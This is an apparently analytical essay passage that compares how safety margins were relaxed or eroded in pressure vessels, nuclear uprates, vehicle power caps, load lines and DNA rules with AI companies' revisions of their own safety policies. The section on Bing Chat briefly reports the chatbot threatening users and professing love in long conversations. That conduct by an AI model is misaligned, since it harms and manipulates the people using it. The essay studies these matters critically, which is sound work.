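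One reason for some caution, from an older explanation of the ASME code, is that Division 1 does not require designers to calculate the high stresses in small areas, such as sharp curves. It relies on the safety factor and some standard design rules to cover them. Better steel does not reduce those stresses, although tougher steel tolerates them better and modern inspection finds more of the cracks they start. The new knowledge therefore replaced much of what the old margin covered, but not its protection against careless operators or unexpected pressures. On balance, the relaxation looks justified.

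Division 2 of the code, which requires more analysis from the designer, already had a factor of 3.0. The Welding Research Council's work led to proposals for several factors, some as low as 1.8, each with its own design and construction requirements. Under these proposals, a manufacturer could use a smaller margin only by doing more to show that it is enough.

Competition may have played a part too. A manufacturer that must use a factor of 4 buys more steel than a foreign rival whose code allows a lower one. The official reasons did not include this, but the Council's comparison with foreign codes would have made any disadvantage obvious. The comparison was also legitimate evidence, because a good record for thinner vessels abroad helps predict how they would perform in America. If the evidence is strong enough by itself to justify a relaxation, the relaxation is not erosion, even if there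 was also a commercial motive.

Accident statistics would have been slow to expose a mistake. If owners replace 3% of their vessels each year, about 30% will have the new, thinner walls after ten years. Even if the new vessels fail twice as often as the old ones, total failures will rise by only about 30%, and better maintenance could hide the increase. Comparing the rules directly is quicker. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) did this for the US pipeline regulator, covering materials, design, fabrication, inspection and testing in recent editions of the code.

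### Raising the power of nuclear reactors

An American nuclear reactor's licence limits how much heat it may produce. This limit is one of the closest engineering parallels to a capability limit on AI, because many reactors could produce more than their licences allow. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, designers gave US reactors excess capacity so that owners could use it later. To use it, an owner must ask the Commission for a "power uprate".

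The NRC divides uprates into three categories. The table uses figures from Fidlow (2026), in *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*.

| Category | Usual increase | What makes it possible | Number approved | Heat output added (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | More precise measurement of the reactor's power | 73 | 3,456 |
| Stretch | Up to about 7% | Spare capacity in the original design | 65 | 8,488 |
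| Extended | Up to 20% | Changes to the fuel and replacement of major equipment | 34 | 12,203 |

The 172 uprates have added about 8 gigawatts of electrical capacity since 1977, as much as eight new reactors would. The whole US fleet has about 97 gigawatts, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*.

The smallest uprates are the clearest examples of justified relaxation. The traditional rule requires owners to analyse accidents as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for instrument error. For a reactor licensed at 3,000 megawatts, that means 3,060 megawatts. If a better flow meter cuts the possible error to 0.4%, the owner can run the reactor at 3,060/1.004, or about 3,048 megawatts, without exceeding the power already analysed. Many real uprates of this kind are about the same size, 1.6%.

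This kind of relaxation is also easy to reverse. In January 2004 the NRC raised the limit at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. Westinghouse then warned the owner that the new flow meter might not be accurate enough. The owner had not yet raised the power, so it had little to lose by going back. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* records that the owner asked for the old limit back and the NRC agreed within a week.

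Every uprate needs a licence amendment. The owner submits analyses of possible accidents, NRC staff check them, and the public has 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. For extended uprates, the staff have followed a dedicated review standard since December 2003. Stretch uprates have no specific guidance, so reviewers use that standard and earlier approvals, according to the NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*. Earlier approvals save work when two plants are alike, but reviewers who rely on them too heavily could repeat the Dee inspector's reasoning.

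### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

In December 2001 the NRC allowed the two reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois to raise their power by 17.8%. In these reactors, steam on its way to the turbine passes through a dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets. In June 2002, about three months after Unit 2 restarted from the outage before its power increase, a plate broke off its dryer and pieces went down the steam line. The owner, Exelon, fitted thicker plates, strengthened the welds and returned the unit to the higher power. A year later inspectors found cracks about 90 inches long. In November 2003 they found that the dryer in Unit 1 had lost a piece of metal about 6 by 9 inches, which nobody could locate.

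The NRC (2004) thought it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown. But the vibration had also damaged a relief valve, which protects the reactor from excess pressure. Unit 2's dryer had more cracks by March 2004, after about eight months at the higher power, according to the NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon*.

The force of flowing steam rises roughly with the square of its speed, so 17.8% more flow means about 39% more force. Vibration can grow much more than that if the flow excites a resonance. *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification* traces the trouble to a resonance of this kind in the pipes leading to the relief and safety valves. As with the bridges, the increase in scale made a previously less important effect critical.

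Reviewers had examined the uprate carefully but looked for different problems. A member of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recalled that when the committee supported the uprate, it had worried about corrosion from the faster flow, not vibration and cracking. Exelon and the NRC had also given the dryer less attention because it has no safety function of its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), a group critical of the industry, described the uprate as an experiment and quoted Exelon's own finding that the root cause was "a lack of industry experience". The description is fair, because the uprate was a justified relaxation only for the parts that engineers had analysed and was margin erosion for the dryer.

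After the first failure, Exelon had repaired the part that broke without removing the cause, much as NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings. By spring 2004 the company had promised in letters to the NRC not to run either reactor continuously above the old power without the agency's approval, and it confirmed this in May. Engineers later put instruments on a replacement dryer to find the source of the vibration, then fitted side branches to the steam pipes to damp it. This proved very effective, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating*. Two other plants, Vermont Yankee and Hope Creek, raised their power without changing their dryers, according to the same interview.

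Reactors with extended uprates have run for roughly 600 reactor-years since their approvals without a meltdown. By the formula for clean records, that rules out only a yearly chance of a meltdown above about 1 in 200 per reactor. The case for their safety therefore rests on the analyses, and the dryer problems showed, with little harm done, that analyses can be incomplete.

### Pressure for larger and faster uprates

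The NRC has approved no stretch or extended uprate since 2017, largely because they were unprofitable. Now electricity demand is rising again, partly because of AI. A 2025 executive order calls for 5 gigawatts of uprates by 2030. In October 2026 Google signed a 20-year agreement to support 890 megawatts of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). Later that month the Department of Energy offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion for uprates (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*, last updated in March 2026, lists 32 applications through 2032, 20 of them for extended uprates. Together they would add about 2.4 gigawatts, roughly half the target.

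Reviews are also getting shorter. *Analytical and Review Efficiencies for Power Uprate Submittals* (Sarikaya, 2025) reports that the NRC took 31 months to review the extended uprate at Nine Mile Point 2 and 23 months for Peach Bottom. The NRC's target is now 12 months. Reviews can be faster without being worse, since the staff can reuse methods and the industry has decades of experience. But another executive order told the NRC to cut review times, and such an order doesn't show that particular checks were unnecessary.

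The NRC's *Powering Up* describes a "graded approach" to licensing, which gives some topics closer scrutiny than others. This is sensible in principle, but a graded review in 2001 would probably have given steam dryers low priority. Engineers have since learned about dryers, and Fidlow expects most extended uprates of this reactor type to include a new one, but the next part to fail could still be one that nobody worries about today.

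Reactor vendors see potential for even larger increases, to about 30% above the original power for boiling-water reactors. Fidlow writes that these would need new fuel or core designs, changes in the rules for safety analysis and a change in the vendors' stance on power limits. New fuel can add margin, but a change of stance can't unless new measurements or calculations support it.

### What someone could have checked beforehand

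The kind of evidence behind each change was the most useful sign of whether it was sound, and it could be checked before any of the results were in. The Dee inspector had a record of shorter bridges that had not fallen down. The designers who dropped Roebling's trusses had decades without a wind disaster, but mostly on bridges that still had the trusses. ASME had data from vessels that engineers had deliberately burst, and the owners of reactors with small uprates had better meters. The Quebec and box-girder bridges probably belong with the erosion cases, since their builders extended an accepted method without establishing that it still applied.

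This check would not have caught the problem at Quad Cities, where the owner had submitted extensive calculations. The warning sign there was how far the change went beyond what engineers had already analysed. A 1.6% uprate with a better meter stays within an existing accident analysis, while a 17.8% uprate sends more steam through every pipe and valve. The size of a step is only a rough guide, because the Quebec span collapsed despite being barely longer than its predecessor, and cable-stayed bridges grew much longer without a comparable disaster. But a larger step is more likely to turn a minor effect into a major one, so it needs evidence about more parts of the system.

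A new generation of AI models is more like an extended power uprate than an uprate based on a better meter, because greater ability affects everything the model does. A developer might have excellent evidence about whether a model helps with weapons, for example, but little about how it behaves when a software tool fails halfway through a long task.

Owners also responded differently to doubts. At Fort Calhoun, the owner restored the old limit because one instrument might be faulty, before anything had broken. At Quad Cities, the owner returned Unit 2 to the higher power after its dryer broke, with only an incomplete explanation of the failure. That decision was a warning sign even before inspectors found the long cracks in 2003.

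## Industries that agreed to hold performance down

Some producers have held performance down with much less supervision than nuclear reactors get, sometimes under unwritten agreements. As with a capability limit on AI, the maker holds back a product that could do more.

### Japan's 280 PS cars

Japanese carmakers had already accepted one cap on speed in the 1970s, when the police and government were worried about street gangs who raced cars and motorcycles. According to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008), the Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association (JAMA) suggested a device to cut off fuel at 180 km/h. The highest legal speed was about 100 km/h, so the device didn't affect law-abiding drivers.

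Road deaths in Japan rose in most years from 1980 to 1992 and passed 10,000 in 1988, according to the Cabinet Office. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association then asked carmakers to limit engines to about 280 metric horsepower, or PS (276 hp in British and American units), according to The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History*. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* dates the agreement to 1989 and says carmakers wanted to avoid a horsepower war as well as improve safety. The agreement had no legal force. Nissan lists exactly 280 PS for a sports car launched in July 1989 (*Fairlady Z 300ZX*) and for its 2002 successor.

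The Japanese carmakers' horsepower cap covered the advertised figure, and actual engine output exceeded it. Mitsubishi rated one sports car at 276 horsepower in Japan and 320 in the United States, although Car Throttle reports no mechanical difference between the two versions. In-house tuning divisions could exceed the cap openly, and Nissan's sold a car with 400 PS (about 395 horsepower).

Owners and magazines have also tested Nissan's Skyline GT-R, which kept the same official power figure through three generations. These tests measure power at the wheels, which is typically about 15% lower than at the engine. The table combines readings collected by the car importer Import A Vehicle with one from Jalopnik's *I Took My Nissan Skyline GT-R To A Dyno*. Dividing each reading by 0.85 gives the estimated engine power.

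| Car | Reading from | Horsepower at the wheels | Estimated at the engine | Compared with the advertised 276 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation (R32) | Import A Vehicle | 230 | 271 | 2% less |
| First generation (R32) | Jalopnik | 281 | 331 | 20% more |
| Second generation (R33) | Import A Vehicle | 285 | 335 | 21% more |
| Third generation (R34) | Import A Vehicle | 308 | 362 | 31% more |

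Each reading comes from a single used car, and the cars were tested on different machines. Jalopnik's had a non-standard exhaust and possibly other changes, and the R34 was a special version with different turbochargers. The two R32 readings differ too much to show whether that model was within the cap. But the Import A Vehicle readings suggest that real power rose with each generation while the official figure stayed the same, much as a bridge's official safety factor can stay at 2 while its real margin shrinks.

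Honda was the first company to take advantage of the agreement's end, but it probably did not break the agreement. Popular accounts credit it with doing so. Engineering Community's *15 Years at 276 HP*, for example, says Honda publicly broke the agreement in 2004. The dates suggest a more orderly end. In June 2004, car forum member go go go (2004) relayed a newspaper report that the industry association had decided to drop the cap, in *JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end*. According to The News Wheel, JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for its end in July. Honda (2004) launched its 300 PS Legend on 7 October.

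Koeda's stated reason was that JAMA had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. Deaths had fallen after 1992, to 8,326 in 2002 by JAMA's count. But cars had gained airbags and anti-lock brakes over the same period, which could have hidden some harm from extra power. The data also could not show the effect of a 280 PS limit, because the fastest cars had exceeded it.

The forum's summary of the newspaper report also gives commercial reasons. Imported Porsches and Mercedes with 400 horsepower faced no cap, Japanese companies were building stronger versions of their own cars for export, and some people thought the cap was holding back the development of brakes and suspension. Competition from outside the agreement seems to have mattered more than any new safety finding, although better safety equipment gave the carmakers a partial justification.

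The cap had still limited actual power to some extent. In 2007 Nissan launched a GT-R with 473 horsepower, 71% above the old cap. A carmaker could report 330 horsepower as 276, but buyers and rivals would hardly have accepted that figure for a car with 473.

### Motorcycles and the 300 km/h limit

In the late 1990s, motorcycle makers competed over top speed. Honda's fastest model reached 177 mph in magazine tests, and in 1999 Suzuki's Hayabusa reached 194 mph. Kawasaki was preparing a model rumoured to reach 197 mph. Some European politicians and regulators wanted to ban imports of these motorcycles. According to the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa*, European and Japanese manufacturers responded by voluntarily limiting top speed to 300 km/h (186 mph) from 2000.

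The manufacturers did not all comply at once. Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed* describes how Kawasaki cancelled a press launch to fit its new ZX-12R with different electronics. The restricted bike reached 187 mph in a test, while Suzuki's 2000 Hayabusa reached 191. Kawasaki complied first and lost out to its rival, like the developer in the two-developer game that keeps its limit while the other relaxes. Suzuki largely complied from 2001.

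The first open challenge came in 2007 from the Italian maker MV Agusta, which had apparently never joined the agreement. It named a motorcycle after the bike's claimed top speed of 312 km/h (194 mph). Magazine tests ranged from 185 to 193 mph, so the bike may barely have passed the limit that MV Agusta advertised breaking, the reverse of the Japanese cars. BMW's S 1000 RR reached 188 mph in 2010, although Cycle World named BMW as the company that had proposed the agreement. In 2014 Kawasaki announced a much faster motorcycle but sold it only for racetracks.

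The agreement to limit the speed of street-legal motorcycles has weakened, but this has not started a new race for higher top speeds. On some bikes, the limit now applies only to the display. Jalopnik reports that their digital speedometers stop at 299 km/h and show dashes while the bike continues to accelerate. Yet a BMW sold from 2019 has reached 193 mph, only about 4% over the limit and no faster than the best test of the 1999 Hayabusa.

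According to Jalopnik, the agreement faded as the threat of regulation did. It probably faded slowly because manufacturers lose little by obeying it. Few riders can ever use 186 mph, and higher speeds are hard to reach because air resistance makes the power required rise roughly with the cube of speed. Going from 186 to 200 mph takes about (200/186)³ = 1.24 times as much power. Riders who want the extra speed can also bypass the limiter, so manufacturers can keep their promise without fully restraining their customers.

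### How deep a ship may sit

A cargo ship earns more per voyage when loaded deeper, but it has less reserve buoyancy and takes on more water in a storm. The load line is a mark on the hull that must stay above the water. The British politician Samuel Plimsoll campaigned for one in the 1870s, and an act of 1876 made British owners paint it on their ships. The act let owners choose where to put the line, and one captain is said to have painted his on the funnel. Parliament did not require owners to place the line according to official tables until 1890.

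British owners then complained that foreign competitors could carry more cargo in similar ships because other countries had easier rules or none. In 1906 the Board of Trade, the responsible ministry, revised the tables so that many British ships could load deeper. It argued that shipbuilding had improved since experts drew up the tables in the 1880s. That year a new Merchant Shipping Act also extended load-line rules to foreign ships using British ports.

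Applying the rules to foreign ships and allowing deeper loading were two remedies for the same complaint. Applying the rules to foreign ships removed some of the disadvantage without making any ship less safe. Deeper loading needed a separate justification, and better construction was a legitimate one if the new tables gave extra depth only to stronger ships. But British law could not regulate a foreign ship trading between two foreign ports, so some competitive pressure remained, and it is hard to tell how much the experts allowed for it.

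Critics, including seamen's representatives, later blamed the change for ships that sank with their crews, and its defenders denied that it had raised losses. Annual totals could hardly have settled the argument. If a fleet lost 100 ships in an average year, ten of them because they were loaded too deeply, and the new rule made such losses 50% more common, the expected total would rise from 100 to 105, while chance alone would move it by about 10 from year to year. After 16 years there would be 80 extra losses against a chance variation of about 40, just enough to notice. But by then other changes would also have affected losses of ships and lives, as steel replaced more iron and wireless saved some crews. A detailed inquiry into each sinking would have been more informative.

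The load line remained in use after it was revised. International conventions in 1930 and 1966 extended it to most of the world's shipping. The 1966 convention again let some large ships load deeper, partly because steel hatch covers had replaced weaker wooden ones. This is closer to a clear case of justified relaxation, because the stronger covers identifiably made up for the lost safety margin.

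### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They mostly used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some feared that a modified strain might escape and spread a toxin or a cancer gene. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions that would let most work resume.

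The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976, which banned some experiments and assigned containment levels to the rest. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment relied on bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. At its second level, called EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA in the wild. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion cells, so a spill of that size could still release up to ten cells able to do so.

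The microbiologist Roy Curtiss built the first strain to meet this standard and named it χ1776 for the bicentenary of American independence. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, and burst if it grew without a supply. It also needed added thymine or thymidine to make DNA, and bile killed it. These deliberate limits on its capability made the strain troublesome to use. It grew slowly, required special ingredients and could die from traces of detergent left on glassware. If a culture was contaminated, tougher bacteria easily overran it.

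The rules slowed researchers down and made some lose races to competitors. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert and his team flew to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene. Genentech and its academic partners succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco had used a DNA carrier before NIH certified it, and they destroyed the resulting clones. Pressure to relax the rules was therefore strong well before anyone could know whether they were necessary.

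NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in stages. A revision in December 1978 lowered the containment required for many experiments, and another in January 1980 moved most work with E. coli K-12 to P1, the lowest level of physical containment. Few laboratories then had reason to put up with the weakened strain χ1776. In 1982 NIH rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, so institutions that took its money still had to follow them.

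Much of the evidence came from tests. In experiments published in 1975, volunteers swallowed K-12, and the bacteria disappeared from their guts within days. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because it lacks many of the traits needed to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so a random animal gene would rarely work in a bacterium.

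The most direct test of the feared situation took place under P4 containment. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into bacteria and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Some preparations that carried two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics argued that this result deserved more attention.

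The absence of accidents was much weaker evidence. The first major relaxation came only two and a half years after the guidelines, and a cancer caused by an escaped gene might have taken decades to appear. The record also lacked the most worrying experiments, because the guidelines had prevented them. If laboratories had completed 10,000 experiments without causing an illness, the formula for clean records would have ruled out only rates above about 3 illnesses in 10,000 experiments. A rate just below that would still be far too high if one illness could start an epidemic.

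So the relaxation looks justified for E. coli K-12, which had been tested most. The evidence was weaker for other organisms and for harm to laboratory workers. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientific meetings focused on the risk of an epidemic and gave other hazards too little attention. Decades of routine work around the world have since supported the relaxation much more strongly than the evidence available in 1978 did.

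### Why some limits held better

| Limit | Could outsiders measure compliance? | Few producers? | Threat of regulation? | Did users lose much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 PS | Yes, but the agreement covered the advertised figure | Yes | Some, while road deaths were rising | Little on public roads |
| 300 km/h | Yes, on a test track | Yes | Yes, possible import bans | Very little |
| Load line | Yes, from the quayside | No | Already law | Owners lost cargo on every voyage |
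| Recombinant DNA rules | Partly, through laboratory records and inspections | No | Yes, bills in Congress and local restrictions | Researchers lost time and sometimes a race |

Having few producers made the two vehicle agreements easier to start, but it did not make the producers honest. The carmakers could have bought and tested one another's cars, but they had little reason to, since each gained from an arrangement in which everyone advertised 276 horsepower and built cars with more. Motorcycle magazines had no such interest and published whatever their tests showed, which may be why motorcycles' real speeds stayed closer to their cap than cars' real power did.

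The load line has lasted longest, even though it binds thousands of owners and costs them money on every voyage. Shipowners were not a small, cooperative group, so the limit relied on law, and a painted mark made violations easy to see. But the law did not prevent the 1906 revision. Enforcement stops individual owners from cheating, though competition can still influence the people who write the tables.

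The recombinant DNA rules placed a heavy burden on scientists. This created pressure to relax the rules, but it also gave scientists a reason to do the experiments that could justify relaxing them. This approach worked because NIH's decisions depended on arguments about risk that other scientists could examine. Nobody had a comparable reason to find out how the 280 PS limit affected road safety, since carmakers could get most of the extra power without asking for a higher limit.

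A limit on leading AI models would bind only a few producers and have some threat of regulation behind it, but users may lose a great deal and outsiders can only partly measure compliance. The recombinant DNA rules are therefore the closest of the four cases, with one important difference. K-12 was much the same organism in 1980 as in 1975, so each test added to the evidence from earlier ones, whereas test results for one AI model apply less reliably to its successors.

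## How AI developers' own limits have moved

Since at least 2019, AI companies have set limits on themselves and later changed them. The table lists the main changes that became public. Each verdict depends on whether new knowledge or new safeguards replaced what the company gave up, which is the same test used for steel.

| Date | Original limit | Change | Stated reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
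| May to November 2019 | OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 | Released them in three steps | Outside tests; no strong evidence of misuse | Justified relaxation |
| February to June 2023 | Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per conversation | Raised the cap to 30 | Users wanted longer conversations | Undecided |
| October 2024 | Anthropic kept a sixfold buffer below its thresholds | Replaced it with informal estimates | Tests could not measure the buffer | Erosion |
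| October 2024 | Anthropic tested its models every three months | Lengthened the interval to six months | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones | Undecided |
| April 2025 | OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk | Dropped the category | Other policies cover it | Erosion |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard covered most insiders | Excluded sophisticated insiders | They add little to the risk | Undecided |
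| February 2026 | Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | Promised delay only in two situations | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Erosion |
| June 2026 | Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public | Released one with extra safeguards | More confidence in the safeguards | Justified relaxation |
| November 2026 | Anthropic had not declared its AI research threshold met | Declared it met, ahead of observed results | Expected progress | Tightening |

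### GPT-2 and Bing Chat

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI released only the smallest of its four versions because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. The larger versions followed in May, August and November. The last had about twelve times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the first.

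By November OpenAI had some evidence from researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The second-smallest version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the final increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time. Withholding the model now protected fewer people than before, because two young researchers had released their own copy in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing power.

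OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was its weakest argument, because only the smaller versions had been public. The other evidence was good enough without it, although one outside study had found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Microsoft changed its limits much faster. Its search chatbot, Bing Chat, opened to testers on 7 February 2023, and in long conversations it threatened some users and declared its love for a newspaper reporter. On 15 February Microsoft reported that the problems arose in sessions of 15 or more questions, and on 17 February it capped conversations at 5 turns. Microsoft raised the cap to 6 on 21 February, to 15 by the middle of March and to 30 by early June.

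Within a month, the cap had reached the length at which Microsoft had found the trouble. Microsoft's reason for the first increase was that users wanted longer conversations, which doesn't show that the limit was unnecessary. However, Microsoft had also changed the product. For example, users could choose a more precise style, and the chatbot ended many conversations that turned to its own nature. Reports of strange outbursts became much rarer, so these changes may well have made up for the lost safety margin. But Microsoft published no measurements of how the chatbot behaved at each new length, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised the cap because the fixes had worked or without knowing whether they had.

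### The buffer below Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a safety margin. The company measured its models' growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the algorithms. It had to test a model after every fourfold increase, and the tests had to give warning while a dangerous threshold was still a sixfold increase away. A model that only just avoided a warning would therefore be tested again after growing fourfold, but would not become dangerous until it had grown sixfold, which left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for error.

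Anthropic dropped the figure for the buffer from the second version of its policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Anthropic also admitted on its policy page that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, but it thought this posed minimal risk because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew.

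Engineers who can't measure a margin usually make it larger. Anthropic could have kept its sixfold buffer as a crude rule, or raised it. Instead it required its staff to make a case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, with informal estimates of how further development would change the results. A good case might be more accurate than a crude number, but the company itself would judge whether the distance was sufficient. This is erosion, but it is mild because Anthropic had never fully applied the sixfold buffer.

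The same revision lengthened the maximum interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also just missed the three-month deadline by three days. A model can change a great deal in six months, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the problems that testing on each schedule would find.

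Another limit narrowed in May 2025, when Anthropic revised its stricter security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic must stop. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable a year earlier. Anthropic adopted it when meeting the old wording was about to become a burden, eight days before the standard first applied to a model.

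### From a promise to pause to a "significant lead"

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Several revisions kept this commitment but widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable.

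Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the current text, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or will very soon build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

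Neither promise applies when a rival with weaker safeguards is close behind, which is the situation competition makes most likely. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have the evidence that the first promise requires. The second no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Neither would apply to a model that crossed only the threshold for biological weapons, although Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones.

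Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", which means it relaxed the limit because of what rivals might do.

The dates suggest that difficulty ruling out the old threshold was a further reason for the change. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers, but warned that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later the new policy set a higher threshold, which AI crosses only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress. The policy does have a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, which covers part of the danger the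 old threshold addressed. It also says that an earlier research threshold may be worth adding.

The February revision is erosion by the test used here, because nobody had found that the models were safer and nothing Anthropic added to the policy holds a model back. This does not prove that the decision was wrong. In the two-developer game, a developer that expects its rival to relax its limits does better by relaxing its own, however dangerous the result. But if Anthropic revised its policy for that reason, competition caused the limit to loosen, as people who distrust voluntary limits had predicted.

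### The critics' case and Amodei's defence

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes at Anthropic, considers specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In a companion post, Mowshowitz objects that the company now promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy gives Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" the final decision, which supports his objection. He also claims that no hard commitments remain, but this is slightly overstated, since the two promises to delay would bind the company if their conditions were met.

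Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter, METR's director, found the changes understandable but perhaps a bad sign. Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that AI companies created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks that if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, no company would have faced the choice Anthropic describes.

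Events in the same weeks gave each side some support. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so Anthropic is right that a rival may supply what one company refuses to. Yet Anthropic kept its limit at considerable cost, and Axios reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A company can apparently keep a limit on its own when the public knows about it and approves.

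Amodei defended the revised policy in October 2026, arguing correctly that it had improved transparency and outside review. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, covering models it uses internally as well as those it sells. METR reviewed the first report in the spring and published an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommended better surveys of how staff use AI. METR's review of the August report was more critical, and Anthropic allowed its publication.

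The gains have limits too. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trustees who help govern Anthropic ask for one. In July 2026 the company also narrowed access to the unredacted reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Most importantly, a reviewer can criticise a decision but cannot delay a model. Transparency makes erosion easier to notice, and a company that cares about its reputation may respond, but this is a less direct restraint than a promise to pause.

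### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored high or lower.

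The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. As *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model must also have safeguards that meet this standard during development. It is hard to say how much this loosened the limit, because the old scores already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have scored medium. But the old rule described how much risk could remain, while the new one leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. The wording began to matter in September 2026, when the company concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

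OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI for mass political manipulation. It said it would rely on its rules for model behavior, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. All three already existed, so nothing new replaced the limit. The loss was probably small, since OpenAI had never rated a model above medium for persuasion. But a limit is easiest to remove before any model reaches it, because keeping it doesn't yet mean cancelling a product, and no release follows that would make the removal visible.

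Most developers' policies still contain provisions for stopping. In METR's December 2025 comparison, eight of twelve policies stated conditions for halting development, and nine stated conditions for halting deployment. Both totals include Anthropic, based on a version of its policy that it replaced two months later.

### Withholding Mythos, then releasing it

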